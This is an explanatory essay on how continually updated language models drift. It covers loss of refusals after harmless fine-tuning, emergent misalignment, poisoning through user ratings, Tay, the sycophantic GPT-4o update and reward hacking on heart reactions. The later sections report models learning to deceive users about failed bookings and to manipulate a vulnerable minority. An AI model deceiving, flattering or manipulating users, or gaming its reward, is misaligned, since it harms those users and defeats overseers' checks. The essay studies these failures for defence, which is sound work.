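Most tests of forgetting measure whether a model can learn task B without losing task A. A deployed model also has to replace outdated facts and follow slow trends. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight update methods on four kinds of change, mostly using Qwen3-8B. Two methods rewrite the model's instructions or notes, four change all its weights, and two compress information into small added components or temporary weight changes. For most tests, the researchers trained in stages of 500 examples and, after each stage, measured performance on earlier and later ones.

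| Kind of change | Test | What worked | What did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new subject | Tool use, then finance, then biology | Distillation | Prompt rewriting lost its gains in finance |
| Facts that change | Edits to Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026 | Two forms of reinforcement learning | Imitation and distillation hardly learnt the new facts |
| A slow, noisy trend | Predicting share prices from annual reports, 2015 to 2020 | Distillation | Reinforcement learning and prompt rewriting |
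| Results of the agent's own actions | Chains of linked steps in an email program | Written notes, and imitation of a stronger agent | Every system did worse on longer chains |

In the first test, distillation was the only method to finish at or above its starting score in all three subjects. Gains can be lost even when the weights don't change. GEPA, which rewrites only the system prompt, improved by almost 40% on finance and then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage.

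The Wikipedia test showed no damage from distillation to the model's knowledge of unchanged facts once the researchers removed the many edits that only changed formatting and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. Before these corrections, the score on those facts had fallen from about 0.30 to 0.15 over three stages. Distillation still failed to teach the model the new facts, while the two reinforcement learning methods reached about 0.22, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

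Distillation pulls the model towards its earlier answers, which helps when those answers are worth keeping and hurts when they are out of date. Reinforcement learning did badly on share prices because a share can fall after an encouraging report, so a sound prediction often earned a bad score.

In the email test, written notes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Imitating a stronger agent raised the smaller model's success on the same chains from 0% to 40.0%, but the smaller model completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains.

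The comparison is too small to rank the methods conclusively. Each stage involved only about 16 weight updates, and the share-price test checked results against just 50 reports per year. But it suggests that a single update rule is unlikely to suit a general assistant, which meets all these kinds of change at once. Someone has to decide which behaviour should change and which should stay, because the training data alone do not settle that.

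### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Refusal is also a learned behaviour, and ordinary training can undo it. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, showed that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets weakened models' refusals, though less than fine-tuning on malicious data did. Unlike drift driven by users' preferences, this can happen when no user wants fewer refusals.

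Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested whether remedies for forgetting could prevent the loss. They first trained LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests paired with refusals and half harmless requests that looked suspicious. They then fine-tuned it with an adapter on school maths problems, film reviews or programming tasks. The table shows how often the resulting models complied with harmful requests, averaged over three sets of requests.

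| Training method | After maths | After film reviews | After programming | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 24.8% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 23.8% |
| Distillation from the safety-trained model | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 20.4% |
| Replay with stored outputs | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 22.0% |

After training on five thousand maths problems, the model complied with two thirds of harmful requests. Replay almost eliminated this effect. The version in the table, called dark experience replay, stores harmful requests along with the scores that the safety-trained model gave each possible next token. During later training, it penalises the model for departing from those scores. The stored examples amounted to only 5% of the new training data, or 250 examples for maths.

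Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which protected the weights that seemed important for refusals, did much worse than practising the refusals themselves. It also cut the model's programming score from 20.7% to 8.5%.

Replay also worked when harmful requests with harmful answers made up a tenth of the maths training data. The model then complied with 2.3% of harmful requests, compared with 76.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. But it refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, up from 1.3%. Distillation caused far fewer needless refusals, but compliance with harmful requests jumped to 55.6% when the harmful share of the training data reached 20%.

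These results may overstate how well replay works, because the researchers had done the safety training themselves and so had the right examples to store. A company that builds on someone else's model usually doesn't have them.

### A test over four rounds

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues looked for a defence that needs no safety examples in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026). They took three models that their developers had already trained to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned each on four harmless datasets in turn, covering general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that succeeded across the four stages.

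| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Penalty on KL distance from the original model | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Separate adapter directions for each task | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Randomly chosen examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Examples with moderate gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

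The last method leaves out the examples that would change the model most. It calculates the gradient for each example, which is the change to the weights that training on it would produce, then trains on the 20% of examples whose gradients are closest to the median size. Selecting examples at random also helped, so part of the benefit probably comes from training on less data.

The examples with large gradients tended to have very short answers, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. A chat model has learnt to answer at length, so matching a one-letter answer requires a big change. In a separate experiment on general instructions, training on the examples with the largest gradients raised the success rate of harmful requests from 2.1% to 18.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. Training on examples with gradients near the median raised it only to 5.8%.

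Training on large-gradient examples also moved the models closer to their behaviour before safety training. Bach and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning tends to move a model back towards what it learned in its much larger pretraining. Their measurements fit that explanation but don't establish it, since the two changes could have a common cause.

The defence required about 51% more computation and had little effect on average task performance in LLaMA-3.1. Results also varied widely between stages. Ordinary fine-tuning of that model gave a mean of 44.2% with a standard deviation of 22.5 points. A developer who tested only after the last stage could easily miss that a much worse model had been in service earlier.

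EWC had mixed results here too. It roughly halved successful attacks on Qwen2.5 but barely helped LLaMA-3.1. On HarmBench, a broader set of attacks, LLaMA-3.1 did slightly worse with EWC than without it. The KL penalty did almost nothing, which seems at odds with *RL's Razor*. One possible explanation is that harmless training prompts rarely call for a refusal, so a model can stay close to its old answers on those prompts while its answers to dangerous ones change.

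Replay looks like the best-supported protection for a continuously updated model when the developer has suitable examples, but it protects only what those examples cover. Developers can easily write a test set of requests for weapons instructions, but writing one for subtler norms, such as when the model should question a user's plan, is much harder. They also cannot replay examples of a norm they have not thought to include.

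### Narrow training with broad effects

Besides making models more willing to comply with harmful requests, as in the safety tests above, training can make a model behave badly when nobody asks it to. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the original experiment on this effect, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on examples of an assistant writing code with security vulnerabilities. The models learnt to write insecure code, but they also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Researchers call it emergent misalignment because a broad change in behaviour emerges from narrow training.

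Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, so training on code was not enough to cause the change. Insecure code alone was not enough either, because models did not change when the user in the training examples had requested it for educational purposes. The change seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant. An assistant that gives someone vulnerable code without warning is harming them, which is not the case when it writes the same code for a lesson.

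*Re-Emergent Misalignment* treats the effect as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training, which would make it similar to the forgetting caused by maths problems. But overwriting alone cannot fully explain the effect, because training on secure code and educational examples also changed the weights without producing it. These results are compatible with erosion if insecure code directly counteracts something the model learned in safety training, while secure code leaves it mostly unchanged.

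When coding agents learn from use, training on accepted edits can reward security flaws that programmers overlooked. It is not known whether enough of these flaws could cause emergent misalignment, because the experiments used datasets of insecure code, whereas real edits would mix a few flaws with mostly good code. If it did occur, a developer that tested only coding ability after each update would miss it.

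### How much is really lost

A model that performs badly on an old task may still have most of what it needs to do that task well. In several studies reviewed in Andrew Lampinen's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (May 2026), the layers inside a network still carried information about earlier tasks after performance had dropped. Most of the damage was in the final layers, which turn that information into an answer, and retraining those layers restored much of the old ability.

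Lampinen also thinks earlier research exaggerated the problem by testing very small networks. In larger ones, different tasks tend to change different weights, and pretraining reduces forgetting further. Developers already train language models in several stages on very different data, from web pages to reinforcement learning tasks, which would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the previous one. He makes a similar case about loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually gets worse at learning anything new. Standard training techniques reduce that too.

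This argument is strong for knowledge and skills, and it fits the results for self-distillation, but it is less reassuring about refusals. The developer may be able to restore them easily, but users have the weakened model until somebody notices the loss. The old behaviour that survives new training also includes what safety training was meant to suppress. A model that has learnt to refuse can still have the knowledge needed to comply, which may be why training on a few thousand maths problems is enough to bring the old behaviour back.

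## How users can steer a model that learns from them

Training can weaken a model's norms even when no user wants it to. Users can also change those norms through what they type and how they rate the answers, and some will do it on purpose. Microsoft learned this in March 2016, when it released the chatbot Tay on Twitter.

### Tay and XiaoIce

Microsoft aimed its chatbot Tay at Americans aged 18 to 24. The company wanted to study how software understands conversation, and Tay was supposed to get smarter by talking to people, according to Business Insider's *Microsoft says it faces 'difficult' challenges in AI design*. Trolls from websites such as 4chan got Tay to use racial slurs, defend white-supremacist propaganda and call for genocide. Microsoft deactivated it within 24 hours, as BBC's *Tay* reported. Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times by the time it was suspended, according to Wikipedia's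 *Tay (chatbot)*.

Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised that Friday. He blamed a coordinated attack by people who had exploited a vulnerability in Tay. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse, he wrote, but had made a critical oversight for this attack. Fortune (2016) noted that he did not explain what the oversight was.

Some of the offensive tweets could have come from a chatbot that never learned. Tay repeated what users told it to, so people could dictate a slur and share a screenshot. Other tweets were Tay's own replies. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes the account as first parroting users and then generating charged remarks itself. This looks like learning, but the offensive language could also have come from Tay's original training data.

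Microsoft never published how Tay learned. The company may have updated Tay's weights, stored users' phrases for later use, or done neither during those 24 hours. Tay is therefore good evidence that people will try to corrupt a public chatbot as soon as it is released, but it doesn't help much in estimating how much bad feedback a learning system can receive before it behaves badly.

Lee contrasted Tay with XiaoIce, a similar chatbot Microsoft had released in China in 2014. XiaoIce had about 40 million users, and its popularity encouraged Microsoft to try the idea in the United States. Many users confided in XiaoIce about broken hearts or lost jobs, according to a comparison of the two bots from Santa Clara University. A Harvard case study mentions speculation that Tay failed where XiaoIce had not because of America's free speech protections. The bots also had different languages and audiences,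 so we can't tell from their results whether this explanation is right. But the results do suggest that good behaviour by users in one country is a weak guide to what will happen in another.

### Helpers and trolls

Six years later, Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta measured how much damage such users can do. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), they trained a small classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. The messages were real, but simulated users labelled them. Helpers labelled everything correctly, while ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. Each training set had 200 messages, about ten per user.

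The researchers mixed helpers and trolls in equal numbers and tried several kinds of troll. The table shows how often the finished classifier was wrong on a clean test set, with and without their best filter.

| Users in the training data | What the trolls do | Error without filter | Error with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers only | – | 4% | 5% |
| Half ordinary trolls | Usually give the wrong label | 31% | 12% |
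| Half "master" trolls | The same, on messages that are hard to judge | 29% | 11% |
| Half "safe" trolls | Label everything safe | 21% | 10% |
| Half "unsafe" trolls | Label everything unsafe | 22% | 10% |
| Half "lazy" trolls | Often label at random | 16% | 8% |
| Half "gaslight" trolls | Send only unsafe messages that are hard to judge, and label them safe | 21% | 28% |

The filter identifies users whose labels often differ from a model's predictions. It divides the data into parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses that model to predict the labels in the part left out. If too many of a user's labels differ from the predictions, the filter discards everything from that user. For the remaining users, it discards only the labels that differ.

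Both steps helped. With ordinary trolls, removing only individual labels left an error of 19%, and removing only whole users left 23%. Removing exactly the trolls' data would have left an error of 8% rather than 4%, because the classifier would have had fewer examples to learn from.

The filter failed against gaslight trolls. Ju and colleagues tentatively suggest that it failed because the trolls' messages are hard to judge and nobody else in the data labels similar messages correctly. The filter's own model then learns from the trolls that such messages are safe, so it often labels them as the trolls do. The combined filter missed over a third of the trolls' examples, and about a third of what it removed was good data. But these mistakes can't fully explain the failure, because removing whole users raised the error even further, to 38%, although all the data discarded that way came from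 trolls.

This failure matters because a gaslight troll is a fairly realistic attacker. Someone who wants a chatbot to accept a subtle kind of abuse has no reason to mislabel ordinary messages too. But few products will have trolls as half their users. The study also covered only one round of training, so it doesn't show whether errors would build up or correct themselves over many rounds.

### What BlenderBot 3's users did

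Meta also collected feedback from real people through BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the report that introduced the chatbot, describes an agent that continually learns, but in practice Meta saved the conversations and used them to train a successor.

BlenderBot 3 soon made offensive remarks of its own. Joelle Pineau, who ran fundamental AI research at Meta, called them painful to see but defended public demos as necessary (Fortune, 2022). She wrote in Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) that users had flagged 0.11% of the responses as inappropriate.

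In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed about 228,000 of the conversations. Around 30% of participants sent toxic messages or tried to provoke the bot. Only 31% of users rated any messages, and they liked 2.3% of the bot's messages.

Meta then paid crowdworkers to judge some of the same messages. They judged 90% of the liked messages to be good, compared with 83% of those that no user had rated, so a like carried some information. But they also judged 46% of the messages flagged as inappropriate to be good. Some of those flags probably came from trolls, and others may have come from people who noticed something the crowdworkers missed.

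A user-level filter helped much less here than it had with simulated trolls. A model trained on the raw ratings predicted whether a message was good with 80.7% accuracy, and filtering raised this to 82.0%. Training on the crowdworkers' labels instead gave 88.8%. The filter may have had less to remove, because much of the feedback seemed sincere even when the conversation was hostile.

### A small group with half the votes

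A developer that trains on ratings learns only from the people who give them. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 users, and 1,000 of them object to a certain kind of refusal. Each of those 1,000 gives a thumbs down to 20 such refusals. Among the other 99,000 users, one in five rates one such refusal, and 70% of those ratings are positive.

| | Users | Ratings | Positive ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectors | 1,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
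| Everyone else | 99,000 | 19,800 | 13,860 |
| Total | 100,000 | 39,800 | 13,860 |

The objectors are 1% of the users but give 50% of the ratings. In general, if a group makes up a share u of the users, and its members give r ratings each while other users give q on average, its share of the feedback is

ur / [ur + (1 − u)q].

Here that is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.198), or about 50%. Only 35% of all the ratings are positive, so training on them would probably make the model refuse less. But if the silent users think like the others who rated, 69% of all users approve of the refusals.

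Counting only one rating per person would cut the objectors' share of the ratings to 1,000 out of 20,800, or 4.8%. That is still nearly five times their share of users, because most other users never rate anything. The limit also fails if the objectors open more accounts. Signals people give without trying, such as accepting a code suggestion, spread influence more widely, although heavy users still count for more.

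### Changing a model with a few hundred ratings

Even a small share of the feedback can steer a model if it all pushes in the same direction and nobody else is rating replies on the same subject. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with an ordinary user's account, who could write prompts and rate the replies but could not write the replies or edit the training data directly. They mixed the attacker's ratings with ordinary feedback and trained small open models on the result.

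In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker. One goal was to make the model believe in an invented animal. In multiple-choice tests, the model chose the false claim 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% of the time afterward, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The tests used plain questions that anyone might ask, so the attacker had changed the model for every user. Scores on a general knowledge test barely moved, so a developer checking only overall ability would not have noticed the attack.

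Adding more honest feedback did little to weaken the attack. With 100 of the attacker's examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time, probably because the ordinary ratings were about other subjects and didn't contradict the attacker. A large user base gives little protection on a subject that only one person is rating.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With the standard mix, it gave its original answers about the animal and the news. Even when half of 10,000 examples came from the attacker, only 16% of its answers repeated the falsehood. Insecure code was easier to promote, appearing in 60% of the model's solutions to open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues think it is harder to teach a model a new fact than to make it favor something it can already do. That would make norms easier to attack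 than facts, because a model that refuses a request can often already comply with it.

The effect also depended on the training method. Most of the experiments used KTO, which learns from separate thumbs up and thumbs down. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the effect in multiple-choice tests was only about 11%, and 5% of free answers repeated the claim. Hillel and colleagues call the two results comparable, but the second is clearly smaller. They used models with 7 billion parameters, and commercial developers may have safeguards that the study could not examine. The researchers warned major developers and called for better defences, but didn't test any.

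### Deciding whom to trust

Limiting the number of ratings per account would make this attack harder, since it requires hundreds of ratings from one person. Developers could also learn how far to trust each person. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a method that gives every rater a trust value and adjusts it during training. The value rises if the rater agrees with the reward that the system has learnt so far, and moves towards zero if the ratings look random. If the rater consistently disagrees, the value becomes negative and the system reverses the ratings, so even someone who deliberately gives wrong ratings provides useful information.

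The weakness is that the system judges each rater against a reward it learnt from the same raters. If the 1,000 objectors in the example above supply half of the ratings on a subject, the system may come to trust them over the other raters.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method strategyproof if no rater can get a model she likes better by misreporting her preferences, whatever the other raters do. With such a method, a user who slightly prefers short answers would gain nothing by exaggerating and marking every long one as terrible. But the method wouldn't stop someone who truly wants the model to be racist, because that person can get what he wants by rating honestly.

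Tests of these systems also need to include realistic attackers. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) describes an agent that improved its score on new tasks from 21.3 to 34.6 after feedback on 500 tasks from a simulated user. The robustness test made the user's written comments misleading on 20%, 50% or 80% of tasks but left the numerical scores unchanged, whereas a real attacker would falsify both. Since feedback on 500 tasks improved the agent this much, the same amount of bad feedback might also change its behavior a lot.

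### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

None of these defences helps much when the feedback is sincere and most users want the same thing. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

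OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company thinks caused the problem. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably added to the shift toward sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of the user made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

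OpenAI had tested the update before release. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial could hardly have caught the problem because, like the new reward, it measured whether people liked the answers.

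The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough problems to change the model's instructions as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics are good.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help with answers that please people at first and disappoint them later, but it will not help if people keep coming back to a chatbot because it flatters them.

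### How training amplifies a slight preference

Raters don't need a strong taste for flattery to produce a very sycophantic model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training can turn a slight preference into a large change. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, first learns a reward from people's choices between answers, then trains the model to earn more of it. In the idealised version that they analyse, the new probability of answer y to prompt x is

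π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(β r(x, y)),

where π₀ is the original model, r is the learnt reward, and β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees with it 20% of the time. When raters see one answer that agrees and one that corrects the mistake, they choose the agreeing one 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the reward reflects this preference exactly, under the standard way of converting choices into rewards, each unit of β multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by 1.5.

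| Training pressure (β) | Chance that the model agrees with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

The raters' preference was the same in every row. Only the training pressure changed.

The formula also implies that models confident in what they know should be harder to corrupt in this way. If the original model almost never agrees with a false belief, there are hardly any agreeable answers to reward, and the effect nearly disappears. In experiments with several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that the model's behaviour drifted in every configuration they considered.

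One proposed remedy for sycophancy is to subtract a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with the user. The penalty is the smallest correction that keeps sycophancy from rising above its original level. Applying it requires recognising what the user believes and whether an answer endorses that belief. That may be feasible for a wrong date or a miscalculation, but it is much harder when someone wants to hear that quitting their job is a good idea.

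### Training on heart emojis

Meta has tried training on user approval in a live product. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the Love reaction, a heart emoji that people can add to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one. The reactions are most common in areas such as emotional bonding with the AI and personal writing, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly.

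The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart, then used its predictions as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the chatbot, each on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
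| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version was more cheerful, and it sometimes said goodbye when the user had shown no sign of leaving. In the training data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart. This is reward hacking, like Composer's broken tool calls. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

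The 28% increase was small in absolute terms, from 1 heart per thousand replies to 1.28. The biggest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. So the chatbot's personality changed for everyone, including people who wanted help with a spreadsheet, in response to a rare reaction that was most common in emotional conversations. The example of the 1,000 objectors works the same way, but this happened in a real product and nobody was trying to influence anything.

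Users also rarely gave hearts to refusals, so the prediction model gave low scores even to appropriate ones. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Safety still declined somewhat in both versions.

A chatbot trained on long-term use might not avoid these problems. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later, so the same warm tone could score well on both measures. Han and colleagues also warn that retention is much harder to predict from a single reply.

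### Manipulating only the people who can be manipulated

A change in tone is easy to see because it affects everyone. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that a model can also learn to treat a few users badly while behaving well with the rest. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate users. In each round, the simulated users rated the model's replies and the researchers trained it on those ratings.

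They used four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy-like chats, users wanted approval for harmful behaviour, such as taking drugs. The model learnt to encourage them.
- When a flight booking failed because of a technical error that the user couldn't see, the model learnt to say that it had succeeded.
- When users were unsure whether to do something harmful, the model learnt to leave out the risks.
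- When users expressed political views, the model learnt to agree strongly, however extreme the views were.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training when all the simulated users rewarded them. The researchers then changed the therapy chats so that most users rewarded good advice and a small minority rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the model learnt to recognise them from details in their messages and gave harmful encouragement only to them.

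The other 98% of the feedback did not prevent this because the model scored highest by giving each kind of user what that user rewarded. The susceptible 2% supplied nearly all the feedback on how to treat people like themselves. When a behaviour depends on who is asking, a group's share of the feedback from similar people therefore matters more than its share of the total feedback.

Williams and colleagues mixed in standard safety training data, as much as 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped but led to subtler manipulation in the booking task. The model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began to talk users out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

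Ordinary tests missed much of this. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and the difference in scores vanished when only 2% of users were susceptible. Adding safety training improved the scores without removing the problem. The model's written reasoning was also little help in detecting it, because the reasoning usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

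The main limitation is that all the users were simulated, though training a chatbot on the approval of real vulnerable people would raise ethical problems. The researchers also chose situations in which they expected trouble, and they admit that the one about risky decisions was unrealistic. But the result requires only that a few users reward harmful answers and that the model can recognise those users.

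Other evidence makes the result more credible. The researchers saw the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human ratings learnt to mislead their raters on factual and coding questions. Paid raters should be harder to exploit than users, because the model usually has no information about them.

Newer tests measure manipulation directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The experiments measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether those tactics change what participants believe and do, with real stakes for the participants. This is a better check than a sycophancy benchmark, but to catch a model that targets 2% of users, the test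 has to include enough of those people and report their results separately, because an average over all participants could look fine.

### What users know that developers don't

User feedback is still useful despite these cases, because paid experts make mistakes too. Han and colleagues point out that annotators follow the developer's guidelines, and their judgements may not match users' needs. If the guidelines treat ordinary slang as abusive, or medical questions as suspicious, the annotators will pass that error on to the model. Users who get unnecessary refusals can correct it.

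BlenderBot 3 shows how much a developer can learn from use. Crowdworkers judged 94.4% of the responses from its successor, BlenderBot 3x, to be good, compared with 85.3% for the original. Conversations with users also revealed a serious gap in Meta's safety classifier that Meta could not have found with the datasets it already had. On a scale from 0 to 100, the classifier scored between 80 and 94 on four standard datasets, but only 51 at detecting unsafe messages from the deployment. After training on examples from the deployment, it scored 98 on deployment messages, but its score on one of the standard datasets fell from 86 to 79.

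Users' ratings had contributed to the problem with the GPT-4o update, but their feedback after the release helped OpenAI notice and correct it. OpenAI also learned from the episode how many people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had not made a priority.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) argues more broadly for learning from users. It trains models on people's own conversations and follow-up comments, and reports clear improvements for individual users over strong alternatives. It predicts that a deployed model that kept learning this way would improve much more. That may be right, but its experiments used a fixed set of conversations, so they could not show what happens when a model's answers influence the feedback it will learn from next. That influence led to the manipulation in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

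Protecting a model from trolls can also silence people developers overlook. A filter that removes users who often disagree with its predictions can't distinguish malicious users from unusual ones. Every message in Ju and colleagues' benchmark had a known correct label, but questions about norms often have no known correct answer. If members of a small religious community keep flagging a joke that most people find harmless, a user-level filter may discard all their ratings, and a system that reverses the ratings of consistent dissenters would count their objections as approval.

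Developers can reduce this conflict by using feedback to find problems but not to decide the answers. Xu and colleagues got little benefit from training BlenderBot directly on users' ratings. Their most accurate model for predicting good responses used both filtered user ratings and crowdworkers' labels. But this arrangement returns the final say to the developer and the people it pays, so it is better for correcting mistakes than for representing users.

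To represent people, a developer has to ask them, including those who never press a feedback button. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour. Surveying a random sample of users would be a simple start. If the chatbot with 1,000 determined objectors asked 1,000 randomly chosen users about its refusals, and each answered once, only about ten answers would come from the objectors.

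## How a model's norms and its users' norms move together

Even a fair survey of users records what they think after months of using the chatbot. If the chatbot has influenced their views, a developer who trains the next version on their answers passes on some of the old version's norms.

When a society's norms change, sociologists similarly have to work out whether people changed their minds or people with different views replaced them.

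### How norms change among people

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later the opinion was so rare that the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, dropped the question. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) uses this example to introduce two explanations of cultural change. Individuals may change their minds, or people with the old view may die and younger people who never held it take their place, which is called cohort replacement.

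A cohort is a group of people born at about the same time. In *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (1985, first published in 1965), Ryder called the constant turnover of cohorts "demographic metabolism". This turnover lets a society outlive its members, and each new cohort may threaten stability but also gives the society an opportunity to change.

Kiley and Vaisey wrote the two explanations as equations for one person's answer, y, to the same survey question at time t:

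- Active updating: yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ
- Settled dispositions: yₜ = U + vₜ

U is the person's long-standing position, and vₜ is everything else that affects the answer at the time, such as a news story or a misread question. A persuasive news story shifts all later answers too under active updating, but its effect wears off under settled dispositions.

The researchers tested these equations on 183 survey items, using responses from people who had answered three times between 2006 and 2014. If views are settled, someone who gives different answers the first two times is equally likely to repeat either of them the third time. For example, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer on whether abortion should be legal after rape. About 129 of them would have kept the new answer by chance, and 147 did. The difference, about 18 people or less than 1% of the sample, seemed to have changed their minds for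 good.

About 40% of the items showed no lasting change. For most items, the lasting change involved less than 1% of the sample, and it never exceeded 5%. Gay rights were the exception, with people changing their views on all six questions. National opinion on legalising marijuana also shifted a lot in those years, but mostly because younger cohorts replaced older ones.

The method doesn't count a change as updating if it moves everyone the same distance in the same direction, a limitation that matters for chatbots. Each person also took part for only four years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which draws on six long-running surveys, points to growing evidence that adults' attitudes do change after major life transitions.

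It also matters whom people learn from. *Cultural Evolution*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes three routes of transmission, using terms from a 1981 book by Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman. Vertical transmission is from parents, oblique is from other members of the parents' generation, and horizontal is from peers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* describes Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's example of the spread of smaller families in Italy. If daughters had learnt family size only from their mothers, large families should have become more common, because mothers of many children had more daughters to teach. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman concluded that women were also learning from peers and from other women of their mothers' generation. Transmission between peers changes a culture faster than transmission from parents to children, according to the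 Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

### Where fixed releases resemble generations

A frozen model fits the equation for settled dispositions almost exactly. Its weights correspond to U, and a user's argument affects only the current conversation. The company's models change only when one release replaces another, just as public opinion can change without anyone changing their mind. A model whose weights update continuously follows the other equation, because each day's learning starts from the weights that resulted from the previous day's use.

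The comparison with generations is weaker for inheritance. A child isn't born with its parents' opinions, but a developer can start a new release from its predecessor's weights and train it on its predecessor's conversations. If the developer does both, a series of releases is a slow form of active updating, and the norms carry over from each release to the next. A model trained from scratch is more like a new cohort, although its training data may still include a lot of text that earlier models wrote.

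A model learns from its predecessor (vertical cultural transmission) and from its current users (horizontal transmission). Continuous updating speeds up horizontal transmission, so norms can spread from users to the model, and from the model to other users, before anyone has examined them.

Human cohorts also overlap for decades, which gives the old and the young time to argue. A new model release can replace the old one in everyone's conversations within days. Every copy of the new model has the same weights, whereas a human cohort includes people who disagree with each other. However, a developer can withdraw a bad release.

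### A simple model of mutual influence

*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* cites an analysis in which about 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were requests for personal advice or help with decisions about other people. It also cites evidence that language models may influence moral judgements.

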